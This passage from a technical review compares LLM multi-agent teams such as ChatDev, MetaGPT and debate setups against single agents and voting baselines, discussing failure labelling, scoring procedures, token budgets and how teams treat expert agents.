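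Access to evidence may explain most of the apparent benefit of roles in the raw HotpotQA scores. One team of three got 39% right with only the question and 71% with roles, but the study's roles included a "Retriever" and an "EvidenceReader", and the same team scored 74% with tools instead of roles. On the ethics questions, one team of three scored higher with roles such as "Deontologist" and "Consequentialist" (71% compared with 66%), but a team of seven scored lower (56% compared with 63%).

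These results apply to debates, not to ChatDev or MetaGPT, whose agents build software by doing different jobs in sequence. Pitre and colleagues did not study teams that coordinate through shared files or long-term memory.

### Why a labelled fault may not be the cause

A run can succeed despite faults in its trace. Cemri and colleagues found failure modes in successful runs, and 91.2% of the successful debates in the 2026 study contained at least one error. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect verification appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones with GPT-OSS-120B, and in 66% and 14% with Gemini-3-Flash. These large gaps make incorrect verification worth investigating, but they don't prove that it caused the failed runs, since difficult tasks could produce both.

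Different causes can also leave similar signs. If a finished program lacks a feature, the requirement may never have reached the programmer, or the programmer may have ignored it. If a tester also overlooked the omission, that oversight gets its own label, even though it did not cause the omission. Some failures fit no single label. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents trying to agree on a forecast that settled near the midpoint, and the closest MAST mode covers only part of what happened.

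The failure labels are uncertain. When *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final answers and correct solutions, they disagreed about the detailed causes of failure. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the 851 MAST traces using the original judge's instructions. Its macro-F1, an average of its accuracy on each failure mode that ranges from 0 to 1, was only 0.363. Macro-F1 weights rare and common modes equally, and several modes had fewer than 20 examples, so a few disagreements could lower it a lot. Still, a different judge might well produce a different ranking of failures.

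A stronger test of a suspected cause is to correct that step, leave the rest of the run unchanged and see whether the team now succeeds. In the MetaGPT example, researchers could replace the tests for the square function with tests of an interrupted transfer and let the agents continue. If the program still failed, the tester's mistake would not have been the only problem. Because the models' output varies, the researchers would have to repeat the run many times with and without the correction.

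## How the teams compare with each other and with a single agent

Researchers have to run a team and a single agent on the same task to learn which does better, because the team's log can show where the team went wrong but not how a single agent would have done. The papers on MetaGPT and ChatDev also compared the two systems with each other and reached opposite results.

### ChatDev and MetaGPT in each other's papers

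Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with ChatDev on seven tasks from their own collection, SoftwareDev. MetaGPT's programs averaged 3.75 out of 4 for executability, and ChatDev's averaged 2.25. Qian and colleagues compared the two systems with GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the whole program, on their own collection, SRDD. In that test, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's and 36% of GPT-Engineer's.

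The two results for ChatDev can both be right, because the scales differ. Hong and colleagues scored a program 1 if it failed, 2 if it merely ran and 4 if it was flawless. ChatDev could average 2.25 even if every program ran, as long as few did what the user wanted.

The results for MetaGPT are harder to explain. Each failed program scores three grades below the maximum, so an average of 3.75 means that at least 92% of its programs ran, more than twice the share in the other paper. Seven whole-number grades can't average exactly 3.75 or 2.25, so it is also uncertain how many grades were averaged.

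The difference in models probably explains part of the gap. Hong and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4, while Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and a weaker model is more likely to make mistakes in MetaGPT's long structured documents. The tasks also differed, and seven tasks are very few. Each group found that its own system performed better, but it tested on its own dataset and knew how to get the best results from that system.

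### An outside test with real users' actions

Liu and colleagues, who had no stake in either system, built E2EDev from popular web projects on GitHub. Language models drafted the requirements and tests, and people corrected them. One project is an on-screen piano, and one of its requirements is that clicking a key plays the right sound file and highlights the key for 150 milliseconds. The test opens the page in a browser, clicks the key and checks the highlight.

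Even these tests have gaps. In the printed example, the step that should check the sound contains no check at all.

The table gives the share of requirements that each system fully met, averaged over three runs. Self-Collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester, while MapCoder has one agent each for recalling examples, planning, coding and debugging.

| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Cost per project with GPT-4o |
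|---|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 48.7% | 46.0% | $0.016 |
| GPT-Engineer (single agent) | 53.8% | 50.8% | $0.020 |
| Self-Collaboration | 49.0% | 46.8% | $0.016 |
| MapCoder | 49.6% | 47.7% | $0.109 |
| ChatDev | 44.7% | 42.7% | $0.195 |
| MetaGPT | 5.4% | 0.0% | $0.095 |

ChatDev beat MetaGPT here, as it did in its own paper. But GPT-Engineer, which came last in that paper, beat both at about a tenth of ChatDev's cost. The ranking also depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-72B, ChatDev met 43.2% of the requirements, the most of any system, compared with 35.8% for a direct prompt. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, ChatDev met only 11.0%, half the direct prompt's score with that model.

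MetaGPT's scores are very low. Four experts examined 360 of the projects generated by all the systems and attributed 44% of MetaGPT's failures to inconsistent code, such as missing files and syntax errors, often because the engineer had ignored the architect's list of files. The engineer's prompt also contained more than ten times as much text about using tools as about writing code. Another 25% of the failures were missing requirements, partly because the product manager kept rewriting or shortening the user's request instead of restating it.

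Rewriting the request is especially harmful in this test because the browser finds the piano key by an identifier that the request specifies, such as "piano-key-a". If a summary leaves out the identifier, a piano that works for a person will still fail the test.

Something similar happened on HumanEval, where MetaGPT with GPT-4o solved only about 50% of the problems, compared with 85.9% in its own paper. Nearly 30% of its answers gave the function the wrong name, so the tests couldn't call it. If those functions were otherwise correct, the right names would have raised the score to almost 80%. Liu and colleagues used the official code without changing how it works, but it may not have been the version that Hong and colleagues tested. Their result is therefore good evidence that a chain of documents can lose exact details, but weaker evidence about the quality of MetaGPT's 2023 programs.

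ChatDev's main weakness was that it overlooked some requirements, because its programmer received general guidance from an executive rather than the detailed requirements. The teams had one advantage over a direct prompt, as analysing a program's main parts reduced the number of features that worked differently from what the user had asked for.

### What changed when the methods shared one codebase

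Huang and colleagues tried to remove the differences between research groups by rewriting 24 methods, including two single-agent baselines, in one codebase. They compared each method's intermediate outputs with those of the original code, then gave every method the same inputs, model settings and tools. Earlier papers had differed even in how they prepared the MBPP problems.

Scores depend heavily on the scoring procedure. On the MATH problems, AgentVerse scored 79.0% when a language model extracted its final answer and compared it with the correct one. The same outputs scored 25.6% under a common text-matching rule. The language model's scoring matched human judgement in over 98% of cases, compared with 65% for the best text-matching rule. A paper can therefore report a large gain that doesn't exist if it scores its own method with a lenient procedure and copies a rival's score from elsewhere.

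Once the scoring was settled, the differences were modest. With Llama-3.3-70B, a vote among several answers from one model did about as well as AgentVerse and DyLAN on ten benchmarks. With Qwen-2.5-72B, the vote averaged 63.8%, higher than any of the teams.

Some of AgentVerse's runs ended without an answer because the recruiter got the output format wrong. With Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors caused 57% of the incorrect outputs on MATH, 53% on the MMLU-Pro questions and 22% on a set of graduate-level science questions. In those cases the recruited team never got as far as solving the problem, so the failures don't show whether the generated roles were any good. Huang and colleagues analysed only this model in detail, but they saw similar errors in DyLAN.

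### How a gain disappears when the attempts are equal

Methods that share a codebase can still do different amounts of work. A team of five agents produces at least five answers, while the usual baseline is one answer from one model. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the problem with results by Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Method | Average accuracy |
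|---|---|
| One attempt by one model | 67.0% |
| Five agents that debate for two rounds | 71.5% |
| A vote among five separate attempts | 74.7% |

The debate scores 4.5 points higher than one attempt but about three points lower than a vote over five attempts. Those five attempts are the debaters' first-round answers, written before they had read each other's. Stopping after that round and counting the votes would therefore have given a better result for less money.

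Even this comparison favours the debate, because five attempts cost much less than two rounds of discussion. In the second round, each agent has to read the other four answers. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the number of single attempts that would use the same number of tokens is

k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer. With five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as the answers (r = 0.5), k is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. A fair opponent for this debate would therefore be a vote among 20 attempts, not five.

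Sajjadi Mohammadabadi concludes from this that a team's coordination has brought no gain if a baseline with no more resources does as well. Crediting coordination with a gain requires a baseline with at least as many resources as the team. In the nine published studies audited, a team beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it lost its lead when the baseline was a vote or another method that samples several answers. The nine studies include the one by Jwalapuram and colleagues and the scaling study discussed below, so the audit doesn't independently support their results.

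A fair comparison also requires equal tools and information, which AutoAgents and SPP may not have had when they were compared. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a formal argument by Ao and colleagues that if two designs differ in their tools, retrieved documents or transcript length, a difference in performance can't be attributed to coordination. The paper's own experiment compared five ways of organising agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and prompts. On 100 forecasting questions, no difference between any two designs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

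In theory, too, agents that all have the same information should gain little from discussion. Their messages can't contain any evidence that wasn't in the original prompt, so discussion can help only by using more computation. Agents with different evidence could learn from each other, but only if they pass it on and use it properly. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with one open model, agents that each saw part of the evidence debated a question with four options and did worse than random guessing.

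### One agent that plays every role

A voting baseline removes the team's procedure as well as its agents. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the procedure and removed only the separate agents, by running a team's workflow in a single conversation. When it was the reviewer's turn, for example, the program added the reviewer's instructions to the end of the conversation and called the model again. The model could then see everything it had written in its earlier roles.

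They tested this with GPT-4o mini on workflows from AFlow and from their own search method, OneFlow. The averages below cover six programming, mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, and the costs are totals for all six.

| Workflow | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.9 | – |
| AFlow, separate agents | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one agent | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 79.0 | $2.14 |
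| OneFlow, one agent | 79.4 | $1.71 |

One agent doing every step achieved nearly all of the team's improvement over a direct answer. That improvement must have come mostly from the sequence of steps and the instructions at each step, not from having several agents. The single agent was still given the roles as prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the job descriptions themselves helped.

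The savings are less certain than the scores. A model can store and reuse its intermediate calculations for text it has already read, which is easy in a single conversation. Xu and colleagues couldn't observe this storage in GPT-4o mini, so they calculated the cost as if it worked ideally. When they ran Qwen-3 8B themselves, AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds with one agent and 55.0 with several, while OneFlow's was slightly slower with one agent than with several.

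In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), a single agent used roughly four times as many tokens as a team of agents because its prompt contained the instructions for every role at every step. The team did slightly better with most models, but the single agent did slightly better with reasoning models, perhaps because it could see all the roles at once.

Xu and colleagues also prove that one agent can reproduce a team's output exactly, but the proof assumes that every team member sees the whole history. ChatDev and Anthropic's research system are designed to keep some of that history from individual agents. A single conversation also can't reproduce the output of a team whose members run on different models.

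*Do More Agents Help?* provides the missing control for CAMEL by giving CAMEL's pair of agents and a single agent the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same tools. On ten benchmarks, the pair scored 68.6% and the single agent 76.7%. The pair did better on both programming tests but much worse on general knowledge and competition mathematics. It used a third as many tokens as the single agent.

### Gains and losses by type of task

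Most of these benchmarks consist of short questions, which leave a team little to divide. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, chose tasks in which agents have to act, observe the result and adapt. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements, for a total of 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark:

- a single agent
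- independent agents, whose outputs the program simply joins together
- a decentralised team, whose agents debate
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns work and checks it
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents.

The prompts and tools were the same throughout. The table shows average success rates in per cent. 

| Task | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
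|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Web browsing | 31.8 | about 21 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | about 56 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 33.2 | 28.2 |
| Repairing real software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | – | 27.8 |

Compared with a single agent, the largest gain for a team was 80.8% in relative terms, on financial analysis, and the largest loss was 70.0%, on planning. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, so the type of task matters far more than whether a team is used.

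Judging from the logs, the results seem to depend on whether the agents can usefully divide the work. A financial question might need news reports, company filings and an estimate of the effect on operations. Three agents can work on these at the same time, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft task, a single agent that had to make a stone wall took three turns to look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the wall. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

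The budgets that Kim and colleagues describe as matched were only approximately equal. The single agent and the centralised team had almost the same overall success rate, but by the paper's accounting the single agent achieved 67.7 successes per thousand tokens and the team 21.5, so the team used about three times as many tokens. By the rule in *PACE*, this makes the team's losses on planning more convincing, since it lost despite its larger budget. The team's gain on financial analysis is less clear, because some of it may come from the extra tokens.

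Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse. This threshold fits the planning and software results, but on the office tasks the decentralised team improved on a single agent that already completed 62.9%. They call the threshold their most robust finding. However, the single agent's score by itself passed their strictest statistical check, while the term that represents the threshold, which combines that score with the number of agents, did not. The threshold correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks, but each test had only 20 problems, so the individual scores are very uncertain.

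The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact figures may not apply to models of late 2026. If the threshold holds, better models should make teams less useful on these tasks, because a single agent will pass 45% on more of them. Teams might then be worthwhile only on harder tasks.

### Teams that don't defer to their experts

A specialist's value depends on whether the other agents use its expertise. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four agents that had no assigned roles. In one exercise, the team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon, and one agent received the reasoning of NASA's experts. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 79% larger than that agent's error when it answered alone. Telling the team which agent was the expert didn't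 help, as the team's error was still 82% larger than the expert's.

The transcripts show agents compromising. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent praised the argument, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams did worse the more often their agents compromised, and larger teams did worse than small ones. However, the tendency to compromise also meant that a saboteur on the team did little damage.

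The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 41.1% on standard benchmarks, needs some care. It compares the team with an imaginary selector that always picks a member with the right answer, if there is one. Against the best single model, the losses were much smaller:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | Ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
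| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

On four of the five benchmarks, the ordinary team came within two points of the best model. When the researchers named the most reliable agent for each question, the team beat the best model on four benchmarks, but a real user wouldn't have that information.

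Pappu and colleagues conclude that current teams will probably need explicit roles and workflows. Their conclusion is a reasonable argument for a role that gives one agent the final decision, although they didn't test such a role. It is a weaker argument for expert titles, because the agents in the Moon exercise knew who the expert was and compromised anyway.

### Where teams still have an advantage

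The clearest advantage of a team is that its agents can work in parallel, as in the financial analysis and in the broad searches of Anthropic's and Moonshot's systems. This can save time even when the team is no more accurate than a single agent.

A second advantage of teams is that each agent has its own context, which should matter more as tasks get longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) sets out both sides of the theoretical argument. Tran and Kiela argue that, given equal reasoning budgets, a single agent uses information better than agents that pass summaries to each other, and their experiments on multi-step questions support this. But such proofs assume that an agent's accuracy at each step doesn't depend on how full its context is. If accuracy falls as the context fills up, a team can outperform a single agent by giving each agent less to read.

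Small differences in accuracy add up over many steps. An agent that makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without error, and practically no chance of completing a million. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* reports that researchers completed a million-step task without error by splitting it into one-step subtasks, but few tasks can be divided so neatly.

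A tool-using team called Jarvis, which has a planner and several executors, may have benefited from a similar division. In *Do More Agents Help?*, it correctly answered 46.7% of the GAIA questions, compared with 37.6% for a single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. This is a rare case of a team scoring higher with fewer tokens, but it comes from a single run.

The third advantage is independent checking, for which the evidence is mixed. In the study by Kim and colleagues, agents losing track of earlier information caused between 15.8% and 25.2% of errors in the baseline, but only 8.3% when an orchestrator checked and combined the work. Independent agents, whose work nobody compared, showed almost no improvement. The hybrid team had an orchestrator and also let agents message each other directly, but misunderstandings between them made up 12.4% of its errors, compared with 1.8% in the centralised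 team.

More checking can also turn right answers into wrong ones. *Do More Agents Help?* tracked the answers to 371 school mathematics problems in one run of ChatEval, a team whose agents discuss their answers. Between the first expert's answer and the final one, the discussion corrected six wrong answers and spoiled 36 right ones.
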